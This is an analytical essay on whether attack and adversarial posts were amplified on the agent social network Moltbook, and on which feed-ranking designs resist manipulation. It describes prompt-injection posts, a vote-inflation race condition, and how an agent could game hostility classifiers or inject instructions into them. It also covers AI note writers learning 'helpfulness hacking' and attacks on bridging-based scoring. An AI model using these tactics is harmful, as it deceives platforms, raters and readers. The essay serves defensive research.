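The published figures don't show which row is right, so attack posts may have scored much higher or hardly any higher. The result is too fragile to show what agents prefer, because removing four of the 137,485 posts could change it from 6 to either 1.2 or 10.

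The paper reports only means, which are far more sensitive to such outliers than medians. Anyone can calculate medians from the public archive it used, but they might not be very informative. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection, 54% of posts had no upvotes, so the median was zero. It would probably be more informative to compare the shares of attack posts and normal posts that received, for example, at least five upvotes.

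### Where the votes came from

"NUCLEAR WAR" had a score 27 times the number of agents in the data. Accounts that never posted could have cast some of the votes, since Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registrations by early February. But creating an account took a single request to the server, so one person with a script could have created thousands.

A flaw in the vote counter made it easier to inflate scores by letting an agent vote more than once. One agent described it in a post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", with working code that sent 50 votes at once. The flaw was a race condition. The server checked whether an agent had already voted before recording its vote, so if many requests arrived together, several could pass the check before any were recorded. Spinner and Illingworth report in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* that a bot they built to summarise the feed found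 another post about the same problem on 1 or 2 February.

Nobody has shown that this flaw produced the four top scores, but the accounts that wrote those posts look automated. EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, who wrote three of the four posts, were also among the site's four most active commenters. Together they wrote about 65,000 comments, 19% of all the comments Zhang, Mei and colleagues analysed.

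The six-figure scores are also missing from a later dataset by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers the same days and a further month. Its highest upvote count is 7,858. Its 1.3 million posts have 3.2 million upvotes in total, whereas the averages in *Agents in the Wild* imply about 8.5 million points for the first nine days. Moltbook may have corrected the counts or deleted the posts, or the two collections may have missed different material. Repeating the sixfold comparison with the later counts would be a simple way to check it.

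Some posts that were not attacks also had implausible upvote totals. Jiang and colleagues' list of the most upvoted posts in January starts with "A Message from Shellraiser", a mock coronation speech with 316,857 upvotes. It also includes advertisements for cryptocurrency tokens, a philosophical essay and a post about the good Samaritan. The documentation of a software package, *aidaemon 0.2.1*, contains what appears to be saved Moltbook data, including an advertisement for a document-summarising service with 988,163 upvotes, more than any of the four supposed top posts. If people forged these totals, they often did so to promote a product.

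Forged votes also make it harder to explain a post's score by agents' psychology. One post predicted that it would "get a lot of upvotes" and reach first place, and it received 26,729. Spinner and Illingworth suggest that agents made the prediction come true because they respond to confident, direct claims. That may be right, but repeated votes could have produced the same number.

Counting each voter once would remove the repeat votes, but outsiders can't do this because Moltbook's public interface gives vote totals without identifying the voters, according to *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). The paper also measures how unequally upvotes were distributed among accounts, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. Forged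 votes could explain much of that gap, but so could a genuine advantage for accounts that joined early. Even if Moltbook counted each account once, the totals would still include votes from accounts that one person had created in bulk.

### Comments on attack posts

Comments provide a second measure that the voting flaw didn't affect. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and normal posts 3.8, a ratio of 2.1.

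This ratio also depends on a few posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues give "The Scoreboard is Fake", which had 9,941 comments, as an example of prompt injection because other agents could run its code. With about 5,600 attack posts, this one bug report would contribute 1.8 of the average 8.0 comments per attack post, and the ratio without it would be 1.6. Leaving out two more of their examples, an "awakening" post with 3,457 comments and a manifesto against humanity with 2,966, would lower the ratio to about 1.3. These three posts may therefore account for most of the difference, although 1.3 isn't a corrected estimate because normal posts have outliers too.

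Comments don't always signal approval, either. According to the paper, 7.5% of responses to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17% treated the post as a topic for philosophical discussion. Most of the rest were neutral. A ranking rule that counted comments would rank a post higher even when the comments were warnings.

### Negative posts and propaganda

In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) used a language classifier to label the tone of 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments up to 6 May. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts, which received 0.43. Positive posts received 0.38.

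Replies to negative content were mostly neutral, which the researchers call "neutralisation". Despite the term, comparing those replies with all comments on the site does not give the impression that agents calmed things down.

| Tone | Replies to negative content | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 20% |
| Neutral | 53% | 54% |
| Positive | 17% | 27% |

When agents replied to something negative, they were negative 1.5 times as often as usual and correspondingly less positive, but no more neutral. Tone therefore carries over to some extent, though each reply is still far more likely to be neutral or positive than negative. The researchers found little sign that a negative day led to a more negative one afterwards.

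The ratio of 3.6 may partly reflect differences in length and date, because the researchers did not match posts on either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85% of posts with more than 500 words got some response, compared with 17% of posts with ten words or fewer. The share of posts with any comments also fell from 90% to 32% around 5 February, when the site grew rapidly. If negative posts tended to be longer or earlier than others, they would have received more comments whatever their tone. Negative posts also include some that are not adversarial, such as complaints about software bugs, and exclude adversarial posts with a positive tone, such as cheerful invitations to install malware.

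Propaganda had a much smaller advantage. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a language model to label 673,127 posts as propaganda or not, based on whether they used techniques such as fear, slogans or name-calling to push an agenda. The model classed 6.3% as propaganda and 1% as political propaganda. Among posts with comments, propaganda posts averaged 7.8 comments and other posts 7.0, a difference of 11%. About two-thirds of all posts had no comments, and the averages don't show whether propaganda was more or less likely to be among them.

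Agents rarely joined in with the propaganda. Of the comments on political propaganda posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda. Fifty accounts wrote 49% of these posts. Jose and colleagues didn't analyse votes.

### The appeal of identity and autonomy

Several of the highest-scoring posts told agents to awaken or free themselves, and both Zhang, Mei and colleagues and 10a Labs think such themes especially attract agents. 10a Labs sorted 4,943 heavily discussed posts into topics and reported that philosophical and identity-related topics drew disproportionate engagement. If these themes do attract agents, an attacker could use such themes as bait.

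Their own averages are more mixed. Posts about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, compared with 27 for posts about memory and 13 for posts about systems that coordinate several agents. But posts about the ethics and governance of autonomous agents averaged 6, and posts about freedom of choice averaged 11. The highest average I can identify among the listed topics is 233, for posts about agents that work overnight while their owners sleep. Many of these topics contain fewer than 30 posts, so one popular post can change the average a lot.

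The analysis also included only posts with more than 50 comments, so it can't show which topics help a post become popular.

Agents seem to have disliked the cruder attacks. Jiang and colleagues found that a post daring agents to run a command from an outside source was among the ten most downvoted in January, with 100 downvotes. This fits Zenity Labs' tests, in which agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections. Repetitive spam also did badly. One token-claiming message, which 136 accounts posted 2,411 times, had an average score of 1.3.

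### Whether the ranking worked

Even genuine votes could amplify a post only if they affected its place in the feed. Only the hot list used votes, and Zenity Labs found that list stuck, with some posts staying near the top for more than 17 days.

Forged votes can't explain this if the site was using the Reddit-style formula in its public code. Under that formula, 730,718 net votes add 5.9 points to a post's score, and a new post with a single vote overtakes it after about 73 hours. A post would need more than 10<sup>32</sup> votes to stay ahead of new posts for 17 days. This supports Zenity Labs' view that the live site wasn't applying the formula properly.

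Any post stuck in that list, harmful or not, would have reached many agents. Zenity Labs didn't classify the stuck posts, so its report doesn't show whether harmful content benefited more than other content.

Agents also rarely used votes to judge what they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, or 0.016%, and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of votes. Upvoting wasn't an explicit step in the agents' checklist until about 1 March, which probably explains some of this. One post had 99,463 comments by the site's count but only two upvotes.

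Upvotes were almost unrelated to the post features that the researchers measured. Their correlation with length was 0.06, and with the presence of a link 0.02. Length and links are poor measures of quality, so these results don't prove that votes were unrelated to quality. Karma was also almost unrelated to how active an account was. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts. Repeated or planted votes could have produced such totals.

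Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that voting fails to penalise harm, because the ten accounts with the most harmful content received 368 upvotes for every downvote. Voting does fail to penalise harm, but voters didn't treat these accounts unusually well. Across the whole site, the ratio was about 163 to 1 for posts and 785 to 1 for comments.

### How much people wrote

People were behind some of the most alarming material. Fortune (2026) reported that conversations about wiping out humanity "appear to be largely fake". Spinner and Illingworth judge that people probably wrote much of the cryptocurrency promotion, because it closely follows the style of human traders online. Li, cited by 10a Labs, estimated that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

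Influence can mean anything from choosing an agent's personality to dictating every word, so that estimate doesn't give the share of posts that people wrote. The timing of activity doesn't establish that share either. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infer that people ran most agents interactively. But agents running on their own could produce the same pattern if they ran on laptops, because they would stop whenever their owners closed them.

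Researchers disagree about how many accounts acted together. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent, and conclude that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because someone running a hundred agents could open a hundred X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had no description and only a default picture. Many of those may belong to ordinary owners who opened an account just to register, but counting agents per account can't distinguish these owners from someone running many agents.

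If a person wrote the post "NUCLEAR WAR" and a script voted for it, its score doesn't measure agents' preferences, though agents that read the post could still act on it.

### What this means for the three claims

The records give some support to the claim that adversarial posts draw more engagement. Negative posts drew more comments, propaganda drew slightly more, and attack posts may have too. However, none of these comparisons is based on comments per reader, so some of the difference could be because more agents saw those posts. The vote data are too unreliable to show that agents favoured adversarial posts.

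The records don't support the claim that agents produced more attacks because attacks ranked well. Zhang, Mei and colleagues' timeline shows attacks falling from 20% of content on the second day to about 4%, where they stayed. If agents had been copying attacks that ranked well, that share should have risen. Nine days is a short period, and a flood of other spam could have hidden some growth in attacks, so this is only weak evidence against such copying.

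The exposure claim remains untested. Zhang, Mei and colleagues inferred amplification from scores and didn't measure how often agents saw each post. To test the claim, researchers would have to save the hot and newest-first lists at the same moments, label the harmful posts in each, and compare their shares. They would also need a hot list whose order changes with votes, which Moltbook did not have when Zenity Labs examined it.

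## Ranking by something other than engagement

Moltbook's votes were easy to forge and revealed little about the quality of a post. A platform can instead rank posts on some other basis, as Milli and colleagues did with a feed built from readers' stated preferences. Some other designs use software to move each post up or down based on its content, and others reward approval from people who usually disagree. Most tests of these designs used human readers and ordinary human authors, so they don't show how well the designs hold up against an agent that can redraft a post until it passes.

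### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, reordered people's X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server before displaying it. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

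In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the reader's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order didn't change. After three days without changes, the reordering ran for a week. The table shows the differences from the control groups on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
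|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The post-experiment effect on warmth is small, and the margin of error around it nearly includes zero in both experiments. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. The emotional effects did not appear in the post-experiment survey. Most participants (74%) reported no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

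The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But according to ScienceBlog, the published version reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see. In an exploratory analysis in the 2024 version, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which also counts against the simple claim that hostility increases engagement.

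An agent author could exploit the threshold by running each draft through a similar language model and editing it until it expressed only three of the eight attitudes, so that the post kept its place. It could also insert an instruction for the classifier to return a score of zero. A post with a malicious link and no political content would never reach the hostility check. Forged votes would still help any post that the classifier didn't catch, because the extension otherwise keeps X's own order, though they can't undo the demotion of a post it did catch.

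### Five designs over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five designs on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three from a competition among researchers and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied one design, or none, to the feeds of each of 9,386 Americans. The last column shows the change in an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties, in standard deviations.

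| Design | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take conservative-sounding positions, or the reverse | not significant |
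| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five designs, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a changed feed was less polarised than about 51% of the control group. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because participants felt cooler toward their own party. The two-point shift in the X experiment is a different measure.

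The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passes only the 5% threshold. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. All five designs shifted polarisation in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five results together. The X experiment provides better support because it found a similar effect with different people.

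Daily use changed very little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. Users were affected more than the platforms, reporting slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant to read, and that both designs may have displaced posts people valued.

The experiment changed what readers saw but not authors' incentives. Stray and colleagues expect that authors would write more constructively if a whole platform adopted such a rule. Some probably would, but compassion and curiosity are partly matters of style, which a language model can easily imitate. A classifier that rewards personal stories and curiosity might well have promoted the storytelling posts in Zenity Labs' Moltbook campaign, along with the link they contained.

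Challenging Stereotypes would reward an agent for posing as a lifelong Republican who has changed their mind about gun control. Add News is much harder to exploit, because an author can't get onto a fixed list of outlets by rewriting a post. But the list also keeps out every honest newcomer, and someone has to decide who is on it.

### Trying designs on simulated agents first

Field experiments of this size are slow and expensive, so some researchers test feed designs on AI agents before recruiting people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026) used 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers compared several ways to get agents to react to verified news.

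| Change to the feed | Reactions to news per round | Share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added and moved to first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top of the feed worked best by a wide margin, but probably more because of how the model responds to the order of posts than because the posts were news. In the unchanged feed, 70% of reactions went to the first three posts, and the top post received as many reactions whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but the agents may do so because of how language models process long inputs.

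The researchers checked the simulation against an experiment in which people received more news among their YouTube recommendations. They divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed. The result was 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two added posts, and 1.11 for agents with four.

These figures are close, but the test is easy to pass. A program that reacted to posts at random would score 1, because its reactions would follow what was in the feed. The agents with four added posts scored closer to 1 than to the human figure. The check also covers only the added posts. No comparable human experiment has tested the large effect of moving news to the top, and the simulation didn't measure polarisation or whether anyone liked the feed.

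Simulations of this kind can suggest which designs to test on people, but they don't yet replace those tests. They are more informative about agents themselves. On a platform full of GPT-4o-mini agents that read their feeds this way, the rule that picks the top three items would determine most reactions. A design that promotes good content would therefore have a large effect, and so would an attacker who got past it.

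### How Community Notes scores agreement

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Its largest use is Community Notes, X's system for attaching short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses the scores to decide which notes to display, not to reorder the feed, though a platform could score posts the same way.

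Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the model:

predicted rating = general term + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general term reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoints are numbers that can be positive or negative. If the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. Software chooses all the numbers together so that the predictions fit millions of past ratings, without anyone entering data on politics. Raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints, and in practice these viewpoints closely match the political left and right.

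The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint. To appear on X, a note must have a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some further conditions.

Suppose the general term is 0.2, all the rater terms are 0, and each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Eight raters on the plus side rate note A "helpful" and two on the minus side rate it "not helpful". On each side, two raters rate note B "helpful" and three rate it "somewhat helpful".

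| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, plus side | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating, minus side | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the plus side's ratings give 0.2 + note term + viewpoint = 1, and the minus side's give 0.2 + note term − viewpoint = 0, so the note term is 0.3 and the viewpoint is 0.5. Note B's viewpoint is 0 because both sides rated it the same, so its note term is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. B therefore ranks above A by note term, even though A has the higher average rating. Another hundred plus-side ratings of 1 would raise A's average but leave its note term at 0.3.

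The example leaves out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero. Note B, with ten ratings, would therefore score only 0.5 × 10/19, or 0.26, and would need 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40.

Because of this caution, X displays only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold, and found that about a third would pass with enough additional ratings like those they already had. He proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Notes that both X's system and the new rule accepted appeared a median of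 0.9 hours earlier under the new rule.

A displayed note reduces engagement with the post it corrects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But Laprevotte cites research finding that roughly 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by the time the note appears. On a platform as fast as Moltbook, a correction a day later would reach almost none of the agents that acted on the post.

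Bridging blocks an attacker whose accounts all appear to share one viewpoint, but it may not stop an attacker who can imitate both sides. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an operator could have half of its accounts rate like left-leaning users for several weeks and the other half like right-leaning ones. When both halves then approve the same note, the model treats this as agreement across the divide. Laprevotte cites work showing that accounts can manipulate the algorithm in roughly this way, as well as simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could keep a chosen note from appearing. Agents would make it easier to build the rating histories this attack needs, because they can produce weeks of plausible ratings without supervision.

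### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI systems write notes while people do all the rating. It argues that trust in the notes comes from who rates them, regardless of who writes them. It also proposes using the ratings to train the AI writers. A model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and the note term calculated from those predictions would serve as the reward.

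X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. By June 2026, one system, the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team, was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Miller and colleagues, who work on that team, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the programme's first year. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note written by a person and 30% had no note written by an AI system.

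The Community Writer is designed to win raters' approval at every stage. It first predicts which posts could earn a helpful note and skips most of the others. Two models then draft notes, one of them further trained on what raters previously found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

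X also allows successful AI writers to submit more notes. It measures success by the hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all recent notes with enough ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% thus multiplies the permitted output by ten, a much steeper reward than the squared rule in the worked example of selection. A way of writing that wins more approval could soon dominate the supply of notes, whether it is more accurate or only more convincing.

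*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human ones. This doesn't show that AI systems write better notes, since they may choose easier posts. Only 1.8% of the notes that an AI system drafted and people helped revise reached helpful status, partly because they attracted few raters.

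Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes reached helpful status less often (13% against 18%), but they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

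On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. Bridging requires support from both sides, so this difference may help explain why the AI notes' clear lead in individual ratings became such a small lead in the final score.

### Convincing or correct

Li, De and colleagues warned in their proposal about "helpfulness hacking", in which AI writers learn to produce notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. If raters can't always spot the errors, training on their approval will reward some convincing ones. The bridging formula doesn't filter out errors that convince both sides.

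Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, which suggests that approval and accuracy went together when people wrote the notes. The study doesn't show that this is still true now that software optimises for approval. Before raters see a new AI writer's notes, its links must work, its notes must not be abusive, and a model must predict that raters will find enough of them helpful. None of these tests checks whether a note is true, although the Community Writer does research each claim and compare images in a post with those in its sources.

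The tags that raters attach to notes suggest that the AI notes' advantage lies in tone and sourcing rather than in raters finding fewer errors. In Li and Bakker's data, raters more often credited AI notes with good sources (58% against 51% for human notes), and the AI notes did cite somewhat more reliable outlets by independent ratings. Among critical or lukewarm ratings, raters less often called the AI notes biased (15% against 22%). But they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%). They also marked AI notes as unnecessary far more often (37% against 26%), often because the note corrected a joke or an opinion.

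De and colleagues found a similar pattern in 285 revisions of jointly written notes. Suggestions about formatting were associated with nearly the same gain in score as suggestions that challenged a claim. There was no clear difference in gain between suggestions that included checkable evidence and those that didn't. These are correlations in a small sample, but they are what one would expect if presentation counts about as much as substance.

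None of this shows that AI writers have begun to sacrifice accuracy. El and Zou's mixed results on invented figures suggest that they might or might not do so. Independent experts could find out by checking the accuracy of a random sample of displayed notes from each new version of the Community Writer. If approval kept rising while accuracy fell, the writers would be learning to persuade raters.

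Once an AI writer has 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days, X gives it live rating counts, divided into raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoints. The counts help writers withdraw poor notes early, but a malicious writer could also use them to learn which wording wins over each side.

### When the raters share one model

X has let only people rate, but a platform for agents might want agents to do it. The scoring would still run, but it might no longer measure what it was designed to. No experiment seems to have tested bridging with raters that share one model, so the following argument relies on reasoning.

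If all the raters are copies of one model with similar instructions, they will rarely disagree in a consistent way. Their viewpoints will then all be close to zero, so the product of viewpoints will contribute almost nothing to the score. The score becomes roughly an average rating, adjusted for generosity, and a note that the copies tend to rate highly will score well whether or not it is true. The penalty for few ratings won't help much, because thirty-six copies can supply enough ratings to avoid it within minutes while adding little to the judgement of the first.

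Giving the agents different personas would restore some disagreement, but perhaps only on the surface. An agent playing a conservative and an agent playing a liberal may argue about taxes and still fall for the same phrase. Suppose a certain wording raises ratings by 0.4. If it works only on raters with a viewpoint of +1, half of the effect goes into the note's viewpoint and the note term rises by 0.2. If it works on every copy of the model, the note term rises by the full 0.4. Bridging discounts tricks that work on one side but not those that work on both, so an attacker would look for a weakness that all the raters share.

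People share blind spots too, and a false belief common in both parties would pass Community Notes in the same way. But an attacker can test wording thousands of times on a private copy of the agents' model before posting anything, which nobody can do with the American public.

Using raters that run on several different models should make this harder, but how much harder depends on how often those models make the same mistakes. Models that learned from similar text may share many weaknesses.

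The closest existing test is the Diverse Approval design, in which one language model predicted what both parties would value. It produced no significant drop in polarisation and reduced the time people spent on X. But technical delays postponed its start, and the final readers were people, so the result is weak evidence about agents that rate content for each other.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the Community Notes code is public. Researchers could have agents rate a set of notes that includes known falsehoods, some worded to appeal to a particular model. They could then run the scoring separately on three groups of raters: one model, one model with varied personas, and several models. If bridging works among agents, the falsehoods should score poorly in all three groups. If the argument here is right, the specially worded ones should pass in the first two groups and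 mostly fail in the third.

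## Deciding whose votes count and how much

Bridging changes which kind of approval a platform rewards, but a platform can also keep ordinary votes and limit the damage they do. It can restrict who votes, reduce how much votes affect an item's rank, screen items before ranking them, or change how agents respond to popularity. Most of these designs come from platforms for people, and few researchers have tried them with agents.

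### Separate tallies

The simplest change is to count votes from people and agents separately. Suppose a post on a shared forum has 400 upvotes from agents and 12 from people. If people's feeds rank the post by only those 12 votes, a phrase that appeals to every copy of one model can't fill them, but the agents' own feed is no safer than before.

The platform has to know which accounts belong to agents. Honest operators might label theirs, but an operator who wants to influence people has a good reason not to. Labels might also lead agents to follow a tally marked "agents" more readily than an unmarked one. This is an inference from work by Soffer and others, cited by Hashemi and colleagues, that links a model's conformity to the group identity of its peers. No experiment seems to have tested this design.

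### One vote per owner

To limit fake accounts, a platform can count one vote per owner, however many agents that owner runs. Moltbook already partly supports this, since an owner can claim an agent by confirming an email address and posting on X. If only claimed agents could vote, a forger would need an X account for every vote.

Linking an X account is a low barrier, since most of the X accounts linked to Moltbook agents were blank. Mukherjee and colleagues did not treat a claimed account as a sign of authenticity, because both claimed and unclaimed accounts can behave in coordinated and inauthentic ways.

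Even honest owners may not supply independent judgements. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, then n votes contain about as much information as this number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.1, 1,000 votes are worth about 10 independent ones, and so are a million. A limit per owner stops one person from casting a thousand votes, but it doesn't help when a thousand owners run the same model.

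*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, argues that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. Methods for proving that someone is a unique person don't work for agents, because anyone can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. The paper suggests identifying the underlying model, requiring statements from operators, or making operators put up money they could lose.

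### Proof of personhood

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a stronger check on owners. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. The person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they exist and haven't enrolled before. When a platform asks for proof, the person's device shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also supplies a pseudonym that works only on that platform, so the platform can detect when the same person tries to open a second account. Two platforms can't link their records of that person through the credential, even with the issuer's help.

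Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. On a forum that accepted three issuers, one person could hold three accounts. The 14 votes that Zenity Labs planted on one Moltbook post would then have required at least five people.

Attackers can still buy or rent credentials. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that people rented out their keys on Idena, an earlier system that verified members with simultaneous online tests. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. They recommend expiry dates or repeated checks, which would make renting more expensive but not end it.

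Adler and colleagues also suggest that people use credentials to vouch for their agents, so that a platform can suspend an owner whose agent causes harm. Porcelli's design, which relies on the European Union's digital identity wallets, similarly lets a program act within its owner's quota. In both cases the platform can tell that the agent has a human owner, but not whether the owner had any part in the agent's judgement.

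Many people could lose access. According to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and people who fear exposure might speak less freely even if the cryptography works. Issuers would also gain power, and a dishonest one could create extra credentials for its own use. In Porcelli's design, the wallet shows its identity data to only one issuer, which hands out anonymous tokens for use elsewhere. This limits the loss of privacy, but the design excludes anyone without a wallet, and its limit on identities per person depends on a wallet feature that doesn't exist yet.

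### Votes weighted by trust

A platform can instead let everyone vote and give more weight to accounts that other trusted accounts trust. The classic method is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. The operator picks a few starting accounts that it already trusts. Every account divides its trust among others according to its past dealings with them, and the algorithm repeats this calculation until the numbers settle:

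trust in an account = (1 − a) × trust received from other accounts + a × starting trust

An account with more trust has more to pass on, and a is the fraction that always returns to the starting accounts.

Suppose fake accounts trust only each other, none of them is a starting account, and honest accounts mistakenly give them a fraction e of their trust. The fake accounts' combined share of all trust is then:

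(1 − a) × e / (a + (1 − a) × e)

With a at 0.2 and e at 1%, the fake accounts' share is about 4%, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. If e rises to 10%, their share rises to 29%. An attacker therefore has to win over honest accounts, and creating more fake ones doesn't help. SybilGuard, a later design that Porcelli discusses, similarly uses the links between users to limit fake identities.

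Agents could weaken this protection. If many honest accounts run on one model, wording that persuades one of them to trust an account may persuade most of them. Moltbook also has few links that seem to reflect trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of interacting pairs of agents interacted in both directions, compared with 30–60% in human online communities. An agent's number of followers did not correlate with its karma. Moltbook's instruction file initially instructed agents to be very selective about whom they followed, and Moltbook later relaxed this, so even the follower links partly reflect its instructions.

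Weighting votes by karma would probably make things worse, because repeated votes may have produced the largest karma totals. Any trust-weighted system also gives newcomers little say, requires a record of who trusts whom, and lets the operator choose the starting accounts.

### Hiding counts and shuffling the order

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much influence comes from displaying counts and how much from sorting by them. The table shows the Gini coefficient for recommendations across the 48 songs, where a higher value means they were distributed more unequally.

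| What participants saw | Agents, average of 13 models | Increase for agents | Increase for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counts, random order | 0.446 | – | – |
| Counts, random order | 0.706 | 0.260 | 0.153 |
| Counts, most popular first | 0.794 | 0.348 | 0.311 |

Displaying the counts produced about three-quarters of the total increase in inequality among agents, compared with about half among people. It also produced about 60% of the agents' total divergence from independent choices. A platform that stopped sorting by popularity but still displayed the counts would therefore remove only a quarter to two-fifths of the effect among agents.

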